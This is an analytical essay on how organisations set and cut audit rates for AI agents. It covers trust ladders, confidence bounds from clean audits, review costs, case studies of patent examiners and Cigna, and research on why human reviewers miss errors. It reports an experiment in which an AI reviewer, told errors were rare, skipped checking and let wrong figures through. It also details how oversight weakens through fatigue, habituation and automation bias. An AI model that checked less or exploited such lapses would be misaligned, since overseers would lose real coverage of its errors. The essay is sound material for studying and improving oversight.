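# Review costs, reviewer fatigue and commercial pressure to cut AI audit rates

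## Audit rates, trust ladders and two reasons to lower a rate

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by acting on other systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it using its available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. Because agents make mistakes, people usually check some of their work. An agent's audit rate is the share of its actions or outputs that a human reviews, before or after they take effect. Many organisations plan to lower this rate as the agent builds a good record. Lowering it also saves wages and time, so organisations can also do so because their budgets are tight.

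An online shop might use an agent to issue about 1,000 refunds a week. At first an employee approves every refund before it is paid, so the audit rate is 100%. Later the shop lets the agent pay refunds on its own, and an employee reviews a random 20% afterwards. Later still, the shop cuts the sample to 2%. This path follows common advice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists large refunds among the actions that need human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but doesn't quantify that confidence.

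### Approval before, sampling after

The first cut in the example changes the kind of review as well as the amount. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. If the employee spots a wrong refund at that point, the shop loses nothing. But the customer has to wait, and the agent can't work faster than the person approving its actions.

A reviewer who samples refunds after they are issued can't stop them, but may be able to reverse them. The reviewer can also correct the instruction that led to a wrong refund and estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. Sampling therefore works much better against repeated faults than against single large ones. If a misread returns policy causes 50 wrong refunds a week, a 2% sample will include about one of them each week, but it has only a 2% chance of including a single mistaken refund of €9,000.

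The choice between requiring approval beforehand and auditing afterward depends largely on how far an action can be undone. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, suggests human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The framework also describes how Dayos, which sells an agent platform, uses it to run its own IT helpdesk. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of tickets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to how two systems exchange data, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer signs off before anything happens. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which include security changes. Dayos scored each ticket type before launch for severity,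 reversibility and whether a human could realistically review it, so the tiers reflect the consequences of a mistake rather than the agent's record.

### What a given rate catches

How many errors people find depends on both the audit rate and the detection rate, which is the share of the errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer catches. Multiplying the two rates gives effective coverage, the share of all errors that human review catches. If the shop audits 20% of refunds and its reviewer catches half of the errors in them, effective coverage is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%.

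Suppose 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong, which makes 20 a week, and the detection rate stays at one half throughout.

| Audit rate | Refunds reviewed per week | Effective coverage | Wrong refunds caught per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | 10% | 2 |
| 2% | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |

Even when reviewers check every refund, they miss half of the errors in this example. An error that takes effect because no review caught it is an escaped error, and the shop has ten of these a week when every refund needs approval before it goes out. If the shop instead samples refunds afterwards, all 20 wrong refunds go out, and catching one only makes it possible to correct it.

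### How a trust ladder works

A trust ladder gives an agent more autonomy and less review, in steps, as its record grows. Its designer has to decide which record counts, what standard it must meet before review decreases, and what would cause review to increase again.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) answers all of this more explicitly than most. Weber and Taneja work at Pheo, a start-up that builds such a system. Their agent begins by only observing. It then drafts in a sandbox where a supervisor reviews everything, moves on to producing outputs that a person approves before they have any effect, and finally acts alone, with a person stepping in for exceptions. Each skill moves up separately, based on its correction rate, which is the fraction of its last N outputs that a human had to correct. To move up, a skill needs a correction rate that is below a set threshold and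 lower than it was three windows earlier. Where a validated quality scorer exists, enough outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorise the step, and the system logs the authorisation. The skill drops back automatically when the correction rate rises above a second threshold, or when the inputs look too unlike those the agent has met before. To return, it must meet all the conditions again and receive a fresh authorisation.

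Taken literally, the rule could not promote an agent that never needed a correction, because that agent's correction rate cannot fall below zero. Weber and Taneja themselves point out a more serious weakness, which is that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped looking. Their pilot tested the quality scoring, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm and a language model as judge, but not the promotion rule, so it does not show how well the ladder works.

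*The Agentic Company OS*, a position paper by Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), comes closer to the refund example. A skill moves through four levels, from "shadow" (drafts that never run) to "assist" (a human approves each draft), "autonomous-sampled" (the agent acts and a human spot-checks a fraction) and "full" (only retrospective audit remains). Refunds above a threshold always need human approval, whatever the agent has achieved elsewhere. Only a human can raise a level, while a simple rule-based controller may lower one after a severe regression. The paper doesn't specify how outcomes should otherwise change a level, although the whole ladder depends on this. Its headline metric for adoption is "time-to-full-autonomy", to be read against the rates of regression and rollback, and a team judged on that metric has a reason to raise levels quickly.

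Both ladders make it harder to remove review than to restore it. This makes sense because a mistaken demotion wastes some hours of checking, whereas a mistaken promotion lets errors accumulate in work that few people look at. Other designs also withdraw autonomy when performance drops. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair network faults and lose their autonomy for a category of incident after too many failures in it within a time window. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, includes automatic demotion when tracked metrics worsen, for example after an upgrade of the underlying model.

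### What a clean record supports

A clean audit record at the time of promotion only puts an upper limit on the agent's error rate. Suppose reviewers have audited k refunds and found no errors. If the agent's true error rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^k. The shop can rule out any error rate that makes this chance less than 5%. The largest remaining rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is close to 3/k unless k is small, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 clean audits, the shop can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong. It cannot claim that none are wrong, and it would need about 3,000 clean audits to claim a rate below 0.1%.

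The evidence requirements in published ladders look modest by this measure. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes trust tiers for agents that manage software releases. To reach the last tier, where it acts freely with a kill switch and continuous audit, an agent needs a 95% success rate and no policy violations over 100 deployments. That record puts the violation rate below about 3%, but the five failures it allows are compatible with a true failure rate of around 10%. The first step requires 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations, and an agent that got 26 of 30 right might still be wrong more than a quarter of the time. The paper's case study, whose results are partly simulated, describes a rollout with two weeks of recommendations only, two weeks of approvals, then four weeks of narrow autonomy. However long a stage lasts, the evidence it provides depends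 on how many cases someone checks.

How quickly audits accumulate depends on the audit rate. At 1,000 refunds a week, full review produces 300 audits in about two days, while a 20% sample takes a week and a half and a 2% sample takes fifteen weeks. Each cut therefore slows the collection of evidence that would justify cutting the rate again or reversing the cut.

The 3/k rule also holds only under conditions that a busy operation can easily break:

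- The audited cases must be a random sample. If reviewers pick the short, simple refunds, the bound applies to short, simple refunds.
- The agent must behave the same way throughout, and afterwards. Clean audits from before a model upgrade or a new returns policy are weak evidence about what follows.
- The reviewer must miss nothing. One who catches half of the errors doubles the bound, so that 300 clean audits support "below 2%".
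- The shop must fix the number of audits beforehand. If it restarts the count after each error and waits for 300 clean ones in a row, even an agent that errs exactly 1% of the time will get there, after some 1,900 audits on average.

The rule also doesn't account for the size of errors. It bounds how often the agent errs, but one wrong refund in a thousand may be trivial or may be the largest payment of the year.

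### Evidence-driven and cost-driven cuts

A cut to the audit rate is evidence-driven if what audits have shown about the agent's error rate justifies it, and cost-driven if it was made to save money or time and the evidence alone would not have justified it. The two can usually be told apart by asking whether the organisation would have made the cut on the same evidence if review were free.

Asking whether an organisation would still cut its audit rate if review required no wages and caused no delay is too strict a test if taken literally. Such review would be worth having at any error rate above zero, so nobody would ever cut it. The test becomes useful once the organisation has written down in advance which audit rate goes with each error rate. The question is then whether someone who would save no money or time from a cut would agree that the record meets that standard.

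Suppose the shop has decided to audit 20% of refunds once it can claim that fewer than 1% are wrong, and 2% once it can claim that fewer than 0.2% are. Careful reviewers find no errors in the first 300 randomly chosen refunds, which meets the first threshold, so the rate drops to 20%. The second threshold requires 1,500 clean audits in total, and the remaining 1,200 would take six weeks at 200 a week. Two weeks later, the Christmas season raises refunds to 5,000 a week. The two reviewers cannot check 1,000 a week, so the manager cuts the rate to 2% to reduce their workload. The shop has only 700 clean audits by then, enough to claim that fewer than 0.43% of refunds are wrong but not fewer than 0.2%.

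The manager may still have chosen well, because reviewers' time has other uses and checking can take more time than it saves. In *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) calculates when this happens. Let q be the agent's error rate, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error when there is one, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes someone loses later if it is missed. The first minute of checking finds an error with probability of about q/κ, and finding one saves c − R minutes, so checking is worthwhile only if q is greater than κ/(c − R). With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the break-even error rate is about 0.85%, and it takes 352 audits with no errors to show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate is below that. If a wrong refund takes only 30 minutes to sort out later, and κ and R stay the same, the break-even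 rate rises to 25%, so checking an agent with a 10% error rate wastes reviewers' time.

Government guidance is more cautious. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies also recommend graduated autonomy, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand it and when to roll it back. But until security practices and evaluation methods mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The disagreement is largely about c, the damage an escaped error does in Lijo's calculation. A shop has a figure for small refunds, but the figure may be unknown for an agent with broad access to company systems. As c grows, the break-even error rate shrinks towards zero.

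So cost should help set the tolerable error rate, and it can sometimes be a reason to accept less review than the record supports. That second kind of decision causes trouble when someone presents it as a finding about the agent. The manager could write that the shop reviews 2% because it cannot staff more, and that about 20 wrong refunds a week may go out as a result. Someone is then responsible for that risk and can revisit it in January. If the manager writes instead that the agent has earned a 2% audit rate, the next person to read the file has a reason to raise the agent's refund limit, or to start a similar agent at 2%, though no audit supports either step.

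## What a human review costs

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a month, and a reviewer who costs $45 an hour needs two minutes to check each one. Reviewing every action would take about 3,300 hours and cost $150,000 a month, while reviewing a random 5% sample would take about 170 hours and cost $7,500. The hourly rate is close to the average for private employers in the United States, who spent $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). The two minutes are a much rougher guess, because review time varies far more between jobs than wages do.

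### Context, specialists and delay

Reviewers spend part of every review working out what the agent was doing. Someone who checks a refund has to open the order, read the customer's message and find the policy that applied, which takes as long for a correct refund as for a wrong one. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about institutions that receive more AI-written material than they can examine, divides the time per item into triage, judgment and response. Triage means deciding what kind of statement the item is, and so which standard applies to it. Judgment means evaluating it by that standard, and response covers whatever follows, such as writing a reasoned rejection. Naito argues that only judgment takes less time as the AI improves, largely because people check less when errors are rare. If that is right, halving an agent's mistakes doesn't halve the cost of reviewing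 its work.

Professional work takes far longer than two minutes to check. Lijo restates figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from various occupations. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a version of it, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If an expert reviews every draft, the work is at best 3.6 times faster than doing it by hand. If the expert also has to redo every draft that graders did not prefer to a human's work, it is only 1.12 times faster. At $45 an hour, 109 minutes cost about $82, and people qualified to review legal or medical work usually earn more.

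Refusing a health insurance claim on medical grounds normally involves a nurse and then a doctor. Former executives of the US insurer Cigna told ProPublica, for an investigation published in 2023, that this costs a few hundred dollars per refusal. Official estimates of the cost of overseeing AI can look small by comparison. According to DataGuidance's summary, a study for the European Commission estimated that complying with the EU's proposed AI law would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, with human oversight only one of several items. That sum would pay for about a week of full review in the example above, or four or five months of the 5% sample.

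Wages also leave out the cost of delay when an agent has to wait for approval. In the simplest queueing model, actions arrive at random and one reviewer handles them, taking two minutes on average but varying from review to review. An action then spends 2/(1 − u) minutes waiting and under review, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. That is 10 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 40 minutes at 95%. A larger team sharing one queue can keep waits shorter, but waits still rise steeply as the team approaches full use. Keeping them short therefore requires some idle reviewer time. Staffing for 80% use would raise the $150,000 bill to $187,500.

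### When output exceeds reviewer time

According to Naito, the basic constraint is that the number of outputs that need review, multiplied by the time each one takes at the required depth, cannot exceed the reviewer time available. Organisations that review only a sample can multiply the required time by their audit rate.

In the example, full review takes 3,333 hours a month. If a reviewer works 160 hours a month, the company needs 21 of them. Suppose it has five, who provide 800 hours. It then has four ways to deal with the shortfall:

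- It can hire 16 more reviewers, at a cost of about $114,000 a month.
- It can let actions wait, in which case the backlog grows by 76,000 a month.
- It can sample less, and review 24% of actions for two minutes each.
- It can look less closely, and review every action for 29 seconds.

A company that runs its own agent can also give it less work. Naito favours a version of this for patent offices, courts and academic journals, which take submissions from anyone and can't control how many they receive. The volume can jump within weeks, faster than any patent office can train examiners. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and Naito cites trade press that linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

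A steadily growing review load eventually exceeds what a fixed number of reviewers can handle. If the load grows at a rate g each year, multiplying capacity by k delays that point by ln k / ln(1 + g) years. With growth of 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Reviewing a 5% sample instead of everything divides the load by 20, which delays it by 11.4 years. If output doubles every year, the delays are one year and 4.3 years. So a company whose agent's output keeps growing will face repeated pressure to cut the audit rate, regardless of its audit results.

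This argument depends on reviewer time growing more slowly than output. Naito calls this constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and excludes settings where the institution controls its own caseload. A shop that earns a margin on every order can hire reviewers in proportion to its orders. The pressure is strongest where output is nearly free to produce and brings in little extra revenue, such as when coding agents let a software team write more code without selling more software.

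### When checking is worth the time

Whether a company should pay for a review depends on what the reviewer is likely to find. The previous section used Lijo's break-even error rate to decide this. The full derivation also shows how long each check should take.

Lijo treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, a reviewer who checks for t minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is again the average number of minutes needed to find it. With κ at 5 minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%. With q as the error rate, R as the repair time and c as the later cost of an escaped error, the expected cost of a draft in minutes is

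t + q × [(1 − e^(−t/κ)) × R + e^(−t/κ) × c].

Checking for one more minute adds one minute to the total and saves about q(c − R)/κ × e^(−t/κ) minutes. The saving shrinks as the search goes on, because the reviewer has probably already found the error if there was one. If q is below the break-even rate, κ/(c − R), even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute, so the reviewer shouldn't start. This rate is again 0.85% with R at 10 minutes and c at 600. Above it, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking saves exactly one minute, at t = κ × ln(q/break-even rate).

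Suppose 10% of an agent's drafts contain an error. The best checking time is then 12.3 minutes per draft, at which reviewers catch 92% of errors and 0.85% of all drafts get through with an error. If the agent improves and errs in only 2% of drafts, the best checking time falls to 4.3 minutes. Reviewers then catch only 58% of errors, so the share of drafts that get through with an error is still 0.85%. A better agent therefore saves time for reviewers who adjust their effort optimally, but it doesn't reduce escaped errors until its error rate drops below the threshold. Making errors easier to find does reduce escaped errors. If the agent links each figure to its source and κ falls to 2.5 minutes, the threshold and the escape rate both fall to 0.42%.

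A company that wants to stop checking first needs the 352 clean audits that put the error rate below 0.85%. With κ at 5 minutes, a 20-minute audit finds 98% of errors. At $45 an hour, 352 of these audits take 117 hours and cost about $5,300. Moving from full review to a 5% sample saves $142,500 a month in the example, enough to cover the audits within two days. Cost is therefore a poor reason to skip them at high volume. For an agent that drafts ten contracts a month, however, 352 audits would take almost three years.

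Lijo also calculates how much time is lost when a reviewer trusts an agent too much. Suppose the true error rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%. The reviewer checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and wrong drafts get through ten times as often. This saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs but adds about 46 minutes of later harm, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes per draft. A company that doesn't know its agent's error rate should therefore assume a high one, at least while missed errors cause this much harm.

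A small experiment in Lijo's paper tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. In one set of 40 drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this, no errors escaped. When he told it that only 3% did, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. But the reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing, rather than adjusting its effort gradually as the formula recommends. The experiment tested only one model, which was given the time values in a prompt,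 and Lijo doesn't draw conclusions about people from it.

The model has limits that matter when setting a real audit rate. It allows only one important error per draft and no false alarms. The logarithmic formula depends on the assumed search curve and did not hold when Lijo substituted other curves, although over-trust still never improved quality. The model also keeps κ constant throughout a reviewer's work, which is unrealistic for people whose attention declines. Because c is an average, a company that has seen only small errors may set it far too low.

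The formula also includes only the benefit of catching an error, but audits are how a company learns its agent's error rate. If the rate is 0.5% and the company follows the formula and stops checking, it won't notice when a model upgrade raises the rate to 5%. This is a reason to keep auditing a sample even below the threshold.

### When other people bear the harm

So far c has included everyone's losses, but a company that deploys an agent may count only its own. If a wrongly refused refund takes up hours of a customer's time on the phone and only a few minutes of the shop's, the shop has little reason to look for such errors.

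Suppose the company bears a quarter of the harm, so it sets c at 150 minutes instead of 600. The threshold rises to 5/140, or about 3.6%, and the number of clean audits needed to certify it falls from 352 to about 83. The company can then stop checking at an error rate about four times as high. It may follow its written standard exactly, so the cut looks based on evidence in its files, even though the standard leaves out three quarters of the harm.

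The table shows the expected minutes lost per draft if the agent errs 3% of the time. In the first case, the reviewer checks for 6.3 minutes, which is the best length for a check when c includes all of the harm. In the second case, nobody checks, which is best for the company.

| Who loses the time | With 6.3 minutes of checking | Without checking |
|---|---|---|
| The company (checking, repairs and a quarter of the harm) | 7.8 | 4.5 |
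| Everyone else (the rest of the harm) | 3.8 | 13.5 |
| Total | 11.6 | 18.0 |

The company saves 3.3 minutes per draft by not checking, but other people lose 9.7 minutes. If the company bore less than 2.5% of the harm (15 of the 600 minutes), checking would not save it time at any error rate.

### Cutting depth instead of the rate

Organisations can save the same number of hours by reviewing fewer actions or by spending less time on each. Which cut misses fewer errors depends on how much of each review goes into reading context. If reviews last two minutes, κ is still 5 and all the time goes into searching for errors, reviewing every action catches 33% of them. Halving the audit rate lowers this to 16%, and halving the time per review lowers it to 18%, so the two cuts are nearly equivalent. But if the first minute of each review goes into reading the context, reviewing every action catches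 only 18%. Halving the audit rate then lowers this to 9%, while halving the time catches none, because the reviewer runs out of time before starting the search. In both cases, cutting the time per review leaves the reported audit rate at 100%.

#### Patent examiners

US patent examiners review every application. The Patent Office sets how many hours they get for each one, based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allowance by 10 to 15%. For an artificial intelligence invention, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the least complex fields, they get 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

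Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to measure what examiners do with less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through almost 1.2 million applications and compared each examiner's work at different grades. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group roughly at random, so promoted examiners don't systematically receive better inventions.

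Between grade 7 and grade 14, an examiner's grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points, or by 10.3 points after Frakes and Wasserman accounted for years of experience. At higher grades, examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier publications cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. Obviousness made up a smaller share of their grounds for rejection. Arguing that an invention is obvious takes especially long because the examiner has to combine several earlier sources.

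Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the additional grants arose because experienced examiners recognise good inventions sooner. They looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. US patents granted by grade 14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted by grade 7 examiners. The additional patents were therefore probably weaker than average, though a foreign refusal doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid.

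Promotion to the highest grades also reduces supervision, which could make examiners careless however many hours they have. Grant rates rose after lower promotions too, where the formal rules on supervision stay the same, but supervisors may have relaxed informally. Better evidence comes from 2010, when the Patent Office gave every examiner, promoted or not, two more hours per application. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, a working paper on drug patents, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) found that patents on secondary features of drugs, such as how a patient takes them, then became more likely to succeed in Europe as well. Promotions made these patents less likely to succeed there but had no detectable effect on patents for active ingredients, which are easier to search for.

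Lack of time pushes examiners towards approval because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse it, and granting requires almost no explanation. The same bias is likely wherever a reviewer can approve an AI agent's action with one click but has to write a justification to block it. The Patent Office also has a financial reason to approve. As Wasserman told the Senate Judiciary Committee, examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination, and much of the rest comes from fees that the office collects only when it grants a patent.

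The legal scholar Mark Lemley made a serious argument in 2001 for keeping patent review short. So few patents ever reach a court, he argued, that it may be cheaper to let judges examine those few than to examine every application carefully. In Lijo's model, this means that most escaped errors cost nothing, so the average c is low. Wasserman and Frakes estimated this trade-off in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) and reached the opposite conclusion. According to a Jotwell review of their work, doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in legal costs alone. A critic quoted in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) objected that it is irrational to expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000, and that the system for challenging patents is rigged against their owners. The estimate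 doesn't require perfection, but the second complaint has some merit, because part of the evidence for examiners' mistakes comes from such challenges.

Besides creating legal costs, a drug patent that should not exist keeps cheaper generic versions off the market. In their working paper on drug patents, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that spending 50% more time on one year's reviews of secondary drug patents would bring generics to market earlier by a total of 16.9 years across drugs. The gain to buyers would far exceed the cost of the extra hours. But lower expected profits could discourage companies from developing some new drugs, so Frakes and Wasserman leave open whether society would gain overall.

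#### Cigna's bulk denials

An investigation of Cigna by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum describes a much deeper cut in review time. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna built a system called PXDX, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the test or procedure. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for refusal and a company doctor signs the refusal. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patient files, and one doctor described processing 50 claims in ten seconds.

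Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At $200 per claim, the low end of "a few hundred dollars", normal processing would have cost $60 million. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many such cases they had handled.

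The low cost of review changed which claims Cigna refused. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's development, said that Cigna had previously paid many small claims because examining them cost more than paying. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals and save $2.4 million a year. The saving comes to about $135 per claim, less than a normal review costs, so refusing these claims made financial sense only if nobody examined them properly.

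Patients bore most of the cost of mistakes. Cigna expected only 5% of them to appeal, so wrongly refusing a claim usually saved it the price of the test. In Lijo's model, the company's own c is then negative, and checking isn't worthwhile for it at any error rate. One patient, a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to cover a $350 blood test and lost his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna then paid.

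Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews took place after patients had received care, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give details. Muney defended the system, saying that it stops payment for unnecessary or harmful care and that hiring doctors to read every file would add to the cost of medicine.

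Muney's argument would be good if the list were accurate, because a doctor who reads a file only to confirm the refusal just adds cost. ProPublica's figures show how fast the doctors worked but not how many refusals were wrong. Cigna could have estimated this by having doctors read the files for a random sample of refusals. At $300 each, 300 reviews would have cost $90,000, and Cigna expected to save $2.4 million a year on the nerve test alone.

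## Why reviewers stop catching errors

The coverage table for the refund shop was based on the assumption that a reviewer catches half of all errors, whether checking 20 refunds a week or 1,000. In practice, a reviewer's detection rate changes with how long they have spent on the task, how rare errors are, how many similar requests they have already approved and how reliable the system seems. An organisation can therefore review everything its agent does and still catch few of the errors. Psychologists have mostly studied these influences one at a time, in people who watched radar screens, searched luggage or supervised automatic equipment.

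### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers patrolling the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His experiment, published in 1948, replaced the radar screen with a clock hand that moved in regular steps, and observers had to report its occasional double jumps. As Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, detection fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of vigilance research, puts the early drop at about 10%.

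*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on the observer's performance. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Observers might get worse at telling a double jump from a single one, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop looking at the clock. In 1963 two research teams applied the same statistical theory, but one concluded that observers lose sensitivity and the other that they adopt a stricter standard of evidence. Many later experiments supported the stricter standard. Observers may adopt it because they learn how rare the signals are. If so, part of the decline is a sensible adjustment rather than tiredness.

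The clock experiments apply only partly to agent review, because a double jump is over in a moment, while a refund or a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer finishes with it. Some experiments with more complex displays also found little or no decline over several hours, although observers missed signals throughout. Watching Mackworth's clock is more like approving a stream of one-line commands than reading a contract.

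### Rare errors

People also miss rare things when they can look for as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search simulated luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searchers who expect to find nothing give up sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that many of them never look at the part of the image where the target is.

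Other misses are hasty clicks. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found far fewer misses when searchers could correct their last answer. A short delay before an approved action takes effect might therefore help a reviewer who notices a slip, but not one who never read the request. Other attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have had limited success. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn and notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too.

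Detection gets much worse when targets are rarer still. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer's detection rate depends on how rare each kind of error is, as well as the overall error rate. An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong may make dozens of kinds of mistake. A reviewer who catches most of the common kinds can still miss one that occurs once in 1,000 refunds.

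### Prompts that are nearly always harmless

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated, usually harmless signal, and approval prompts can easily become such a signal. Someone who has allowed a hundred harmless commands has learned that clicking "yes" has no bad consequences, and the next prompt looks the same. The vigilance decrement develops within a single watch, whereas habituation can also build up over weeks of short sessions.

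*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that repeated warnings receive less attention over time. In its survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The types included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords or other secrets.

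Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The survey relies on self-reports and can't establish causation, but the result fits Mackworth's finding that urging people to pay attention doesn't help.

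### Trust in a system that usually works

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and stop looking for evidence against it. Complacency, a related problem, is monitoring a system less closely than the task requires. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with monitoring for their attention. Most people who approve an agent's actions are in this situation, since they usually have other work to do.

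Reviewers become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable. In an experiment summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people noticed more failures when the system failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. An organisation that turns its workers into reviewers may therefore lose some of their ability to spot errors, even if the agent is mediocre. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people in medicine are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. An agent's request for approval is similar, because the agent proposes only actions it has already selected as suitable.

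### Why a better agent's errors are harder to catch

As an agent improves, its errors become rarer and people trust it more. Both changes reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse vigilance experiments, can show how large the effect might be.

Suppose every action gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong actions look more suspicious on average, by d′ standard deviations, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct actions. If p is the share of actions that are wrong and a missed error costs V times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest threshold depends on

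β = (1 − p) / (p × V).

At that threshold, the reviewer catches a share Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′) of the errors, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With d′ = 2 and V = 9, this gives the following results.

| Actions that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors per 10,000 actions | Escaped errors per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 1,000 | 159 |
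| 1% | 42% | 100 | 58 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 10 | 9 |

The reviewer in this example is alert and careful, but when errors are rare, most suspicious-looking actions turn out to be fine, so flagging them costs more than it saves. Escaped errors still fall as the agent improves, but by less than the agent's total errors do. Between the first row and the last, total errors fall a hundredfold, while escaped errors fall about seventeenfold.

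Companies that judge the agent by how many errors reviewers find will also overestimate its progress. Between the first two rows, the true error rate falls tenfold, but the number of errors found falls twentyfold, from 841 to 42. A threshold that suits a good agent also works poorly if the agent gets worse. If a model upgrade raises the error rate from 1% back to 10% and the reviewer doesn't notice, the reviewer will still miss 58% of the errors, or 579 per 10,000 actions. A reviewer who noticed would have missed 159.

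The example keeps d′ constant, but the remaining errors may also be harder to notice, because a better model is likely to stop making obvious mistakes first. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers already found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Reviewers also catch fewer errors to learn from, so they get less of the feedback that kept Mackworth's observers alert.

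Lowering the audit rate doesn't by itself make errors more common among the actions a reviewer checks, because a random sample contains about the same share of errors as the full set of actions. A sample that favours risky actions contains a larger share.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

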